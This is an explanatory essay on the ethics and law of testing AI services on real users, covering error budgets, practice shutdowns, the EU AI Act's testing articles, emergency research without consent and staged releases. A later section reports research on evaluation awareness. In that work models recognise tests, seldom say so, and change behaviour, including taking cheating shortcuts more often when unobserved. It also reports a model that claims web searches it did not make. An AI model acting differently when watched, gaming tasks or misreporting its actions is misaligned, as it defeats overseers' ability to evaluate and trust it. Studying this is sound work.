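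Google's engineers responded by setting a target for how much of the time Chubby should be available. If real faults haven't brought its availability below that target in a given quarter, they take it down on purpose. A team that has come to depend on Chubby too heavily then discovers the mistake soon after making it, when it is still fairly easy to fix.

The planned outage works for reasons that don't apply at Hawthorn. The engineers are looking for software faults, which appear whether or not anyone is frightened. Once a team has changed its product to survive without Chubby, the improvement usually lasts, whereas a terrified child may have learned only to fear the loudspeaker. Most of the work also falls on Google's own engineers, who are paid to do it. Some users may still lose service without having agreed to the outage, but they would probably suffer a longer failure later if nobody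 had looked for the problem.

### How an error budget limits the harm

Engineers need a way to decide how much deliberate failure is too much. They begin with a service level objective, which Google's *Implementing SLOs* defines as a target level for a service's reliability. The error budget is whatever the target leaves over. For a service that aims to be available a fraction A of the time over a period T, the permitted downtime is:

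error budget = (1 − A) × T

There are 43,200 minutes in 30 days, so an uptime target of 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes of downtime, and a target of 99.99% allows just over four.

Engineers can measure an error budget in failed requests instead of minutes of downtime. *SLI, SLO, SLA, and Error Budgets*, a handbook chapter on reliability, gives the example of a service that receives 3 million requests in four weeks. With a 99.9% success target, 3,000 of those requests may fail, so an outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half the budget. Under Google's standard policy, once the budget has run out, engineers stop making changes to the service except for urgent repairs and security fixes.

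Accidents, planned outages and risky updates all count against the same error budget. *Google SRE Book*, a reader's notes on the company's manual for running services, adds that Google's teams also use it for experiments with 1% of users and for phased releases. If an accident has already caused 35 minutes of downtime this month, a team with a 99.9% target has about eight minutes left and should probably postpone its planned outage. It should not plan to use all eight, since another accident could happen before the month ends.

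The budget therefore limits the harm engineers choose to cause, though an accident can still exceed it. Engineers also agree on the limit before they have a particular test to defend. Uber and OpenAI could have set a similar rule for their test cars and hacking agents, requiring testing to stop after a fixed number of warnings.

### What the average hides

An error budget counts every lost minute equally, no matter which users lose it. A monthly target of 99.9% allows a 43-minute outage for everyone. If measured by requests, it could also allow one user in 1,000 to go without the service all month, which would be 800,000 people for a chatbot with 800 million users. A company could meet its target every month even if the same small group, such as people who use a screen reader, could never use the service.

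The lost minutes also matter more to some people than to others. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or about 1.2 million people, have conversations in a given week that suggest suicidal planning or intent. If each of them had one such conversation, spread evenly over the week, a 43-minute outage would block about 5,000 conversations.

Sending these people to a backup model would be better than sending them nothing, but the switch wouldn't count against the error budget because, by the usual measure, a service is available even when a weaker model answers. If the usual model gives a harmful answer in 1% of those conversations and the backup in 3%, switching everyone for 43 minutes would lead to about 100 additional harmful answers, and the company would still record perfect availability. An AI company that practises such switches needs a second error budget for worse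 answers, with stricter limits for conversations about suicide, medicine and other subjects where a mistake can injure someone.

### Practice shutdowns for AI services

An AI company has at least two reasons to practise switching a model off. It may have to shut down a dangerous model quickly, so it should know in advance whether the switch works. Its customers may also have come to depend on the model, as Google's teams depended on Chubby. Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted 19 days, more than 600 times the downtime that a 99.9% target allows in a month. A one-hour planned outage beforehand could have warned a business that it had no working substitute.

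Such a test has to be real, because customers who only read about a shutdown won't discover which of their programs fail, but the company can warn them first. It could announce that it will switch the model off for up to 20 minutes at some point in the next month, and then tell users as soon as the test begins. Customers would still have to cope at an hour they hadn't chosen. Employees of UC San Diego Health had similar advance notice of the fake emails, and the National Academies recommend a start signal for drills. Some customers would hire extra staff for the month and look better prepared than they are, but that would do much less harm than leaving thousands of people to wonder whether the service has collapsed.

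For the same reason, a company should label a practice switch to a backup model. ChatGPT's safety router did not label its switches. A company would need to keep the switch secret only if it wanted to learn whether people notice a change of model, and it could test that with volunteers.

Excluding vulnerable people from a test is harder for a chatbot company than for a school, where teachers know many of the children who need help. To find users in distress, the company would have to scan private conversations, and its software would miss some users and wrongly flag others. It could avoid much of this problem by switching off the model only for new conversations and letting those already under way continue. Someone who opened the chatbot in a crisis during the test would still need to see a message with a crisis line at once. Staff can check that the message appears on their own accounts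 before the company cuts off anyone else.

Hospitals and emergency services shouldn't take part in a general shutdown, but excluding them altogether would leave the most dangerous dependence undiscovered. The company could offer each of them a separate rehearsal at a time they choose, with enough people on duty to do the work by hand. The National Academies take the same approach to realistic simulations for police, which are held after pupils have gone home.

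Someone must also be able to end the test early. At Hawthorn, employees told the arriving officers that it was a drill, but by then armed police were in charge and had to confirm it for themselves. An AI company should name the person who can restore the model and decide in advance what will prompt them to do so, such as a sharp rise in failed requests from a medical service. The controls for restoring the model must not depend on the model. AI now writes and runs a good deal of software, so a company might discover during the test that the tool for ending it needs the model it has just switched off. Customers also need a way to ask for an early end, since they may see harm that the company's own measurements don't detect.

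The company should also check whether the more realistic test is worth the extra trouble. It could ask business customers to agree to two shutdowns, one at an announced hour and one at a random time within the month, and count the faults each reveals. Half of the customers should have the unannounced shutdown first, because whichever comes first will find the easy faults and make the other look less useful. If the unannounced shutdowns reveal no more faults than the announced ones, the company can announce the hour in future.

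## Laws on testing with and without consent

A company that plans a practice shutdown of its AI service usually decides whom to warn, whom to exempt and when to stop. In some fields, the law limits these choices. The European Union's AI Act generally requires companies to get people's consent before testing certain high-risk AI systems on them. A United States regulation, 21 CFR 50.24, lets researchers test emergency treatments on patients who are too ill to consent, but only after consulting the community those patients come from.

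### Articles 60 and 61 of the AI Act

The AI Act puts most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets public benefits. Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices, lifts and toys, and AI used as a safety component in one of these products can also be high-risk. The Act mostly doesn't apply to research and testing before a system goes on sale, but it does cover tests in real-world conditions, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Article 60 sets the terms for these tests.

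The company first writes a testing plan that covers the test's aims, methods, places, people and dates, and how the company will monitor it. It sends the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules for products on sale, in the country where the test will run. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval without a reply (*Article 60*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). An overworked authority could therefore approve a plan without any of its staff reading it.

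The company must also register the test in an EU database under a unique number. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex IX*, the entry includes the provider's name and contact details. Tests of systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see. A test may last up to six months. The company can extend it by another six without a second approval if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why.

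The European Union added consent and other guarantees because of the possible consequences for individuals, according to the European Commission's *Recital 141*. Under Article 61, the company must tell people, before they take part:

- what the test is for and what inconvenience it may cause;
- how the company will run the test, and how long they will be in it;
- that they may refuse, or leave at any time, without giving a reason or suffering for it;
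- how to ask for the system's decision to be reversed or disregarded;
- the test's registration number and whom to contact.

The consent must be dated and documented, and each person gets a copy. Anyone who leaves the test can have their personal data deleted. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61* mentions "possible inconvenience" but doesn't list the risk of harm, which the Common Rule requires researchers to describe. A regulator could reasonably say that people must hear a test's risks to be properly informed, but it would have been better to write this into the article.

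Police are exempt from the consent requirement when asking for consent would make a test impossible, provided that neither the test nor its outcome has any negative effect on the subjects and that the personal data is deleted afterwards. The ban on negative effects is demanding, since a face recognition trial that led to someone's arrest would presumably violate it.

Article 60 requires that people who are vulnerable because of their age or disability be "appropriately protected", but does not specify how. These categories may not include adults in a temporary crisis, who were among those most at risk from the update that made ChatGPT flatter users.

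The company must also be able to reverse and disregard whatever the system predicts, recommends or decides. An employer testing software that ranks job applicants could meet this condition by having a person reconsider everyone the software rejected. The condition would be harder to meet for a system that gives patients urgent medical instructions, because a patient may follow a wrong instruction before anyone can withdraw it. Because the condition applies even when participants volunteer, it does more than consent to keep dangerous tests away from the public.

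If the test leads to a serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to property, the company must report it and reduce the danger at once, or else suspend or end the test. Authorities may inspect without warning. The company is liable for any damage under existing European and national law, but Article 60 doesn't create a right to compensation. As with California's AB 316, an injured person must prove a claim under other rules. Article 60 doesn't add an ethics review, but any review that other laws require still applies.

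### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed most of the high-risk requirements but not the rules on real-world tests. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* confirms that Article 60 began to apply on schedule.

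| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Articles 60 and 61, on real-world tests and consent |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each country to have a regulatory sandbox, in which an authority supervises and advises companies developing AI |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in the products in Annex I |

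As of December 2026, the AI Act's testing rules are in force, but most of the requirements that the tests are meant to check are not. To test a hiring system on applicants under Article 60, a company needs a plan, an authority's approval and each applicant's consent. If it puts the same system on sale instead, it doesn't have to meet the Act's main high-risk requirements until December 2027. Even after that, a system already on sale is generally exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Data protection and discrimination law apply either way, but for now the AI Act makes it easier to release such a system untested than to test it with consent. This is close to what Meyer complained of when she described the A/B illusion.

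The Omnibus did not change Article 61 but widened Article 60, which originally covered only the uses in Annex III and now also covers products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. For Section B, which includes cars, aircraft and now machinery, a new Article 60a lets each country decide whether to allow real-world tests. A country that allows them must adopt a framework under which the tester and an authority agree on a plan, and it must notify the Commission first.

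These national frameworks must include most of Article 60's conditions, such as informed consent, but not the one about reversing the system's decisions. That omission is understandable for cars, because a decision not to brake can't be reversed, but it removes the protection that would matter most to people who haven't consented. The Act defines a test subject as someone who "participates" in the test. A passenger in a driverless car clearly does, but a pedestrian crossing in front of it probably doesn't. If so, the tester needs consent only from the passenger, even though the car is more likely to kill the pedestrian. Countries must still ensure a high level of protection for health and safety, and they could use their frameworks to require safety drivers or working emergency brakes.

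Companies can also run real-world tests inside a regulatory sandbox. The Commission issued detailed rules for sandboxes in November 2026. According to the recitals in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), completing a sandbox doesn't count as approval to sell the system.

### The weapons filter under Article 60

If a chatbot company switched on a new weapons filter for 1% of its users, some of them in the EU, Article 60 wouldn't apply, because a general chatbot is not in itself one of the high-risk uses in Annex III. The filter wouldn't be high-risk either, although it looks rather like what the Act calls a safety component, since its purpose is to prevent risks to people's health and safety. Being a safety component makes a system high-risk only if it belongs to a product that Annex I covers and that needs a safety assessment by an outside body, and a chatbot is not such a product.

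Even if the chatbot were high-risk, Article 60 would not apply, because it covers tests run before a system goes on the market and this chatbot already has users. Most A/B tests, holdout groups and staged releases on live services also happen after a system is on the market. Other parts of the Act deal with changes to high-risk systems already on the market, but they don't require the company to ask users for consent before comparing two versions.

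If the company were instead developing a new assistant to rank job applicants, it would have to submit a plan, register the test and get each applicant's documented consent. Applicants could refuse without being disadvantaged, so the employer would need to keep its ordinary selection process running for those who did. The Commission's AI Office would probably supervise the test instead of a national authority, because the Omnibus gave it exclusive responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

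Article 60 would not cover most of the cases in earlier sections either. Facebook's emotion experiment and ChatGPT's safety router both changed services that people were already using, for purposes that Annex III doesn't list. Hugging Face never took part in OpenAI's hacking test, so it would not have been a subject even if the article had covered the test. European data protection law would still restrict how a company used people's personal data, but a bad answer can harm a user without any misuse of that data.

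### Emergency research without consent

An unconscious emergency patient can't agree to join a trial, and the treatment may be useless by the time doctors find a relative. If researchers could never test treatments on such patients, doctors would have to keep using treatments that nobody had properly compared. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted 21 CFR 50.24 in 1996 to allow some of these trials without consent. The rule applies to products that the FDA regulates, whoever funds the research, so it covers privately funded trials that the Common Rule might not.

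An ethics board may approve a trial without consent only if a doctor who isn't involved in the trial agrees that it meets the rule's conditions. The main ones are:

- The patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and a trial is necessary to find out what works.
- The patients can't consent, there is no time to ask their representatives, and researchers have no reasonable way to identify future patients in advance.
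- Taking part offers the patients a prospect of direct benefit, supported by animal studies and other evidence, and the risks are reasonable given their condition and the standard treatment.
- The researchers could not practicably do the trial if they had to wait for consent.

A prospect of direct benefit means that the treatment might help the person who receives it, not only future patients. This requirement prevents researchers from using an unconscious person purely as a source of knowledge, however valuable.

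The researchers must also consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and from which its patients will come. Before the trial begins, they must tell the public about their plans, the risks and the expected benefits, and afterwards they must publish the results and describe who took part. The ethics board should take residents' objections seriously and may demand changes or reject the trial, but it can also approve the trial over those objections.

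Researchers must keep trying to reach a relative while there is still time for the treatment to work, and give that person a chance to refuse. They must inform the patient as soon as possible. A committee independent of the sponsor monitors the data as it comes in to see whether one group is doing worse.

### The PolyHeme trial

PolyHeme was a blood substitute that the American company Northfield Laboratories made from human haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. It could be given to patients of any blood type and kept much longer than donated blood. Ambulances at the time generally carried only salt solution, which replaces lost fluid but carries almost no oxygen, so a product like PolyHeme might have saved people who would otherwise have bled to death on the way to hospital.

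Northfield tested its blood substitute, PolyHeme, under the emergency rule in a trial that finished enrolling patients in 2006. Paramedics gave badly injured patients with very low blood pressure either PolyHeme or salt solution, chosen at random. In hospital, patients in the salt solution group received donated blood if they needed it. Those in the PolyHeme group could keep receiving PolyHeme instead, up to six units in the first 12 hours after the injury.

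People who had heard about the trial could opt out by wearing a bracelet that said they declined, but they had to wear it constantly in case of an accident that would probably never happen. Visitors to the city, and residents who had missed the announcements, had no real chance to opt out.

Ernest Moore and colleagues reported the results in the *Journal of the American College of Surgeons* in 2009. The trial enrolled 714 patients at 29 trauma centres.

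| Outcome | PolyHeme | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Died within 30 days, all patients as randomised | 13.4% | 9.6% |
| Died within 30 days, patients treated according to the trial's plan | 11.1% | 9.3% |
| Had a serious adverse event | 40% | 35% |

With about 350 people in each group, a gap of 3.8 percentage points means roughly a dozen more deaths with PolyHeme. Chance could have produced that gap. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be anywhere from one percentage point fewer deaths to more than eight points more, so the trial neither proved that PolyHeme killed people nor showed that it was as safe as standard care. Moore and colleagues considered the outcomes comparable and thought PolyHeme worth having where blood was unavailable. The FDA declined to approve it in 2009.

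While the trial was still running, Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson objected to its design in a 2006 open letter to ethics boards in the *American Journal of Bioethics*. They accepted the case for using PolyHeme in the ambulance, where the alternative was salt water. But once patients reached hospital, they could receive donated blood, an established treatment for severe bleeding. The rule allows research without consent only if existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, so they argued that it could not cover the hospital stage.

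Northfield had a scientific reason for continuing. Half of the patients reached hospital within 26 minutes, which was too short to show whether PolyHeme could keep a soldier or a farmer far from a hospital alive for the many hours they might have to wait. Donated blood also has risks, and some researchers suspected that it contributed to organ failure in injured patients.

These are good reasons to want the data, but they don't justify collecting it from people who hadn't agreed. Patients in a city hospital went without donated blood so that researchers could learn how to treat people who have no access to it. The hospital stage offered those patients little that blood didn't, and would mainly have benefited people elsewhere. Northfield could have switched patients to donated blood on arrival unless they or a relative agreed to continue. The longer comparison would have had fewer patients,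 but their participation would have been voluntary.

The consultation also depended on what Northfield disclosed. In February 2006 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on an earlier trial in patients having planned surgery. Of the 81 who received PolyHeme, 10 had heart attacks within a week, compared with none of the 71 others. A committee later reviewed the trauma trial without knowing which patients had received PolyHeme and found no clear difference in heart attacks, so the earlier result may have been misleading. Even so, residents deciding whether to wear a bracelet would have wanted to know about it.

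### The DETOUR Act

US Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced the Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act in 2019, and versions of it were introduced again in 2021 and 2023. The bill would have forbidden online platforms with more than 100 million users to divide people into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments without each person's informed consent. Agreeing to general terms of service would not have counted as consent. Most of the attention went to the bill's ban on "dark patterns", designs that trick people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make.

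The bill would have required each platform to set up an independent review board that could approve, change or reject such research. Platforms would also have had to tell users regularly about experiments on them meant to increase engagement or sales. The Federal Trade Commission would have enforced these rules. Facebook's 2012 experiment would almost certainly have needed both consent and review, though Facebook would have chosen its own review board.

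The bill would have required consent to split users into groups for an experiment, but not to give everyone the same new version. This was a serious weakness for safety tests, because a company could have avoided the consent rule by launching an untested safeguard for all its users at once. The bill also had no equivalent of the Common Rule's waiver for minimal-risk research, so a harmless comparison of two warning messages might have needed the same consent as an attempt to change people's moods.

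Congress never passed the DETOUR Act. The 2023 version lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and it is unclear whether any bill now before Congress would revive its proposed rule on experiments.

### Tests on millions of users

Having many users makes it easier for a company to test only on volunteers, though companies often say their scale makes asking for consent impractical. Suppose a chatbot company invites 10 million people to try its weapons filter and 3% agree. If each of the 300,000 volunteers sends one harmless message and the filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of these messages, the company will see about 150 false positives. That is enough to estimate the false positive rate to within about 16%, and easily enough to distinguish the new filter from one that wrongly blocks 0.38%. The company could also send each volunteer the information that Article 61 requires, record the answer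 and let people leave by changing a setting.

Volunteers would be much less useful for testing whether the filter stops attackers, because attackers are unlikely to sign up. The company could instead pay experts to attack the filter. Testing a safeguard against self-harm is harder, because people in crisis may be less likely to volunteer, or less able to decide carefully if the company asks them at that moment. The emergency rule seems more suitable here than the AI Act. The rule's conditions don't legally cover an ordinary chatbot, but a company could adopt them voluntarily.

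A chatbot company's test of crisis safeguards would probably fail one of the rule's conditions. The rule assumes that researchers can't identify future patients, but a chatbot company can message every account holder before any crisis and ask whether they would accept being in a comparison of safeguards if they were ever in distress. Northfield's bracelet was a poor way to record a refusal, but an account setting works without the user having to remember it. The company would have less excuse for skipping consent than an ambulance crew has, although people who use the chatbot without an account would be harder to reach.

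The emergency rule's direct-benefit condition would also usefully separate safeguards that help the user from those that protect other people. A better response to suicidal messages might benefit distressed users. A weapons filter that blocks a student's chemistry question doesn't benefit the student, so by the rule's logic the company couldn't test it without consent. But the rule was written for patients in mortal danger and makes little sense for risks as small as a blocked question, which the Common Rule's waiver handles better.

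Consultation is harder to apply to chatbots. A trauma centre serves a city with residents' groups and local newspapers, but hundreds of millions of chatbot users don't form a community like that. A company could still consult the people a particular test is most likely to harm. It might ask students and laboratory researchers about a biology filter, and ask people who have survived a suicidal crisis, and the clinicians who treat them, about a self-harm safeguard. They couldn't consent for everyone else, but they might notice a problem the company had missed, as the critics of PolyHeme did.

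Independent monitoring would be the easiest safeguard for a chatbot company to adopt, because the company already collects the data. A committee could review each group's results and have the power to stop a test when one group is clearly doing worse, and outsiders could read the results afterwards. The AI Act offers nothing quite like this, because it relies on the company to oversee its own test and on an authority to inspect it.

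Neither law guarantees compensation for people injured by a test. Article 60 leaves their claims to ordinary liability law, and 21 CFR 50.24 doesn't require sponsors to compensate patients they enrolled without consent.

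## When a realistic test is worth the risk

The law lets companies decide whether to run most live tests of chatbots, so each company has to judge whether a test is worth the risk. The only good reason to expose real people to that risk is to learn something important that safer methods can't show.

### What real use reveals

People use products in ways their makers don't foresee. OpenAI's testers were unlikely to call ChatGPT "Nexus" before asking it to shorten an answer, but doing so helped trigger the safety router for one user. Some harms are too rare to appear among a few hundred testers, and others take weeks to develop.

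A newer reason for realism is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 records of AI models at work and asked it which were tests. It classified 98.9% to 100% of each kind of standard test as tests, compared with only 5.4% of real conversations.

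Models seldom mention that they suspect a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic also examined the internal activity of the newer Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, it found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong in which cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

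Whether models behave better or worse when tested seems to vary. In a quick experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling the models they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what it measured did, with correct and incorrect descriptions shifting their performance in opposite directions.

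A developer therefore can't correct its test results by assuming that every model behaves somewhat worse in real use. But some of the problem may come from how the tests are written, and a developer can improve those without exposing anyone to risk.

### How many people a rare harm reaches

Suppose a new version of a chatbot harms each user with probability p. The chance of seeing at least one case among n users is:

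P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a harm affects one user in 100,000, a company needs to test on about 300,000 users to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. On average, three of those users will suffer the harm.

A rarer harm requires a larger test, but the expected number of victims stays the same for a given chance of seeing a case. If the harm affects one user in a million, the company needs about 3 million users for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and it should expect three victims. For a 99% chance, it should expect between four and five.

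This assumes the company notices every case. If it notices only one in ten, it needs ten times as many users for the same chance of finding the problem, and should expect 30 victims instead of three. Better monitoring can therefore spare more people than choosing a better test size.

The calculation also assumes that the harm never happens without the new version. Suppose instead that one user in 100,000 would have suffered it anyway and the new version doubles the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, the company would need about 2.4 million people in each group, and the new version would harm about 24 people who would otherwise have been fine.

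A test that finds no cases of harm is only limited reassurance. If 300,000 people use the new version and the company monitors closely but finds no cases, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 100,000. Among 800 million users, a rate just under that limit would still mean almost 8,000 victims.

### What a staged release can and can't change

A staged release limits how many people a company harms before it notices the problem. The table is based on an assumed 800 million weekly users and a harm that affects one in 100,000 of them each week.

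| Share given the new version | People | Expected victims in a week | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 80,000 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 0.1% | 800,000 | 8 | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 8 million | 80 | Almost certain |
| 100% | 800 million | 8,000 | Almost certain |

Starting with 0.1% of users instead of everyone would spare almost 8,000 people in the first week, if the company notices the cases and stops. Starting with 0.01% would spare a few more at first, but there is a 45% chance that the company would see no cases and widen the release.

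Some people still have to receive the new version first. If the company starts with its own staff or with enthusiastic customers, it may miss a harm that mainly affects teenagers or people in crisis. It also needs a comparison group to tell whether the new version caused the harms it sees. Users who haven't yet received the new version can be that group, as long as the company chose the first recipients at random.

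A short test can't detect a slow harm, however many people take part. For example, a new version of a chatbot might make some people dependent on it, but only after eight weeks of use. If the company gives it to 1% of users in the first week, 10% in the second, half in the third and everyone in the fourth, everyone will have had it for at least five weeks when the first cases appear. Adding users to the first stage wouldn't reveal the harm sooner, because that stage lasts only a week.

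The company could keep the first stage small for two months, or leave a small group on the old version after the release. Both options delay the benefits for some people if the new version is better.

The same problem affects AI agents that work on one task for a long time. OpenAI paused its staff's use of a long-running model after several incidents and wrote new tests based on the failures. It argues that a test should resemble real use in length as well as subject, and reports that models that did better on the new tests also behaved more safely in real use.

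### Safer ways to learn the same thing

A company has several options that expose people less than a general release does. The table starts with the safest.

| Method | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, played by another AI model | Uses that nobody thought to simulate, and real people's reactions | Computing time |
| Replay, in which the new model answers past conversations | Reactions to the new answers, and very rare or slow harms | Computing time and some privacy |
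| Shadow run, in which the new model answers live messages but users see only the old model's answers | Reactions and slow harms | A second answer to every message, and some privacy |
| Paid volunteers | People who wouldn't sign up, such as many of those in crisis | Payment, and any harm to the volunteers |
| Small staged release | Slow harms, and harms too rare for the group's size | Any harm to people who may not have agreed |

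Simulated users are the natural way to start, because they can act out a suicidal crisis a thousand times without putting anyone in danger. But someone has to decide what they say, and a model may easily recognise a scripted crisis as a test.

A shadow run shows how the new model handles today's messages, including ones about events too recent to appear in older conversations. This works with a chatbot that only writes, but it is dangerous with an agent that can send emails or delete files. As Williams and colleagues point out, an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the harm its developer is trying to predict.

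The researchers simulated the tools as well. They took about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using a coding agent and had an AI model generate what each tool would return. A separate model then tried to tell the real record from the simulated one. At first it chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. When the researchers gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only access to online services, the error rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% that guessing would produce.

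Replay and shadow runs both use people's messages for a purpose they may not expect, even though users don't see the new answers. A company can limit the intrusion by including only people who have agreed, removing names and other identifying details, and reporting only totals. Automatic removal can still fail, because a detailed account of a family crisis may identify someone without naming anyone.

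Volunteers can know what they are agreeing to. Finding a harm that affects one person in 100,000 would take 300,000 volunteers. Recruiting them at $10 each would cost $3 million, which a large AI company can afford. About three of them would still suffer the harm, though they would have accepted the risk.

### OpenAI's replay of 1.3 million conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation is the best-documented example of replay. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after one of the user's messages, and had a newer model write the next answer. Another AI model then checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as forbidden sexual content or lying about using a tool. After the newer model was released, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations to test their forecasts.

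The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, across four releases. The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before it came out. They improved the method and revised the forecasts after the release, but before looking at the results.

Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the real rate of one type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, drawn from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, correctly predicted seven.

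The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. For GPT-5.4, replay did no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. But it did better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, which are the ones a company most needs to know about.

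The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it has searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real figure was 35.2. Most of that gap came from differences between the replay software and the live service. The researchers estimate that if OpenAI could remove those differences, the largest remaining error would be a factor of about 2.5.

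Replay might have caught the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users. The flattery often showed in a single answer, so OpenAI could have counted flattering answers to old messages if someone had thought to look for them. Replay couldn't have shown whether users would become dependent on the flattery, because it stops after one answer.

It also misses faults that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. If 800 million people each sent one message, a fault at that rate would affect 4,000 of them. OpenAI therefore still pays experts to attack its models and writes tests for rare, severe dangers.

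Privacy protections make the sample less complete. OpenAI left out temporary chats, business accounts, and the conversations of people who don't allow this use of their data. It also had to leave out conversations with attached files because of technical limits. Someone discussing a suicidal crisis may be more likely than others to choose a temporary chat. If so, replay would under-represent the people who most need a safeguard.

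Outsiders have more trouble checking the results, because AI companies usually can't share private conversations with independent researchers. Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT and explicitly agreed to have their anonymised chats released. The method's forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own data, though it still identified the better of two models 64% of the time. The WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones, also released with users' consent, might work better.

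### Van de Poel's conditions

Even after the best replay, some questions can be answered only through real use. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, asks when it is acceptable to answer questions this way. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to assess its risks and benefits, and describes introducing one as a "de facto social experiment".

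Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, its makers can still change it easily but don't know its effects. Once the effects are clear, people may depend on it too much for its makers to change it. This happened to OpenAI within months when users became attached to GPT-4o. Van de Poel recommends introducing technology gradually and learning from the results, under 16 conditions.

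| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoid harm | There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits. The experimenters monitor the risks while respecting privacy, are able and willing to change or stop the experiment, contain the risks as far as is reasonable, and expand gradually. They keep the experiment flexible so that society doesn't become locked into the technology, and avoid weakening society's ability to cope with surprises. |
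| Do good | Social benefits are reasonable to expect, and it is clear who is responsible for what. |
| Respect autonomy | People know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw. Democratically legitimate bodies have approved it. |
| Be just | Vulnerable people stay out of the experiment, get extra protection or particularly benefit. The hazards and benefits fall fairly, and harm is reversible or else leads to compensation. |

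Van de Poel doesn't rely on informed consent alone, because a new technology may affect everyone in a city, and giving each person a veto would block it no matter how large the benefits. People also can't be informed of risks that are still unknown. The argument about vetoes is weaker for chatbots, because a company can give a new version only to the users who accept it.

He means the conditions as duties that stronger moral reasons can override, and some would need to be set aside when testing AI safeguards. If users could withdraw from a test of a weapons filter, attackers would be the first to leave. Seeking democratic approval for every small change to a chatbot would also be impractical.

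Meyer defends A/B tests from almost the same premise as van de Poel, that releasing something without a comparison is itself an uncontrolled experiment. She concludes that companies should run more comparisons, whereas van de Poel concludes that a release should meet many of the conditions we expect of an experiment. These conclusions are compatible, and both are needed, because a randomised test can still be reckless, and a cautious, gradual release may teach the company little if it has nothing to compare the results with.

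A useful rule has to cover untested launches as well as declared experiments. Otherwise, companies could avoid the conditions by launching to everyone without measuring the effects, the same gap that weakened the DETOUR Act.

### Five conditions for a live test

These arguments suggest five conditions that a company could check before a live test:

1. The answer would change a decision.
2. No safer method would give the answer.
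3. The company can detect the harm and reverse it.
4. The company has fixed a stopping rule in advance.
5. The company has protected bystanders.

To meet the first condition, the company should write down what it will do after each possible result. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new version would injure one user in 100,000 each week. Launching it to 800 million people would cause 800 expected injuries in the first week. A one-week test on 300,000 people would cause 0.3 expected injuries and, with perfect monitoring, reveal a dangerous version 95% of the time. If the company cancels the launch whenever it sees an injury, the expected injuries from the first week of a launch fall from 800 to about 40. If it would launch whatever the test showed, the test puts people at risk without preventing any of these injuries.

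Under the second condition, a safer method counts even if it is imperfect. If replay shows that a filter blocks far too many harmless messages, the company already knows it has to fix the filter. It should use the live test for what remains unknown, which often makes the test much smaller.

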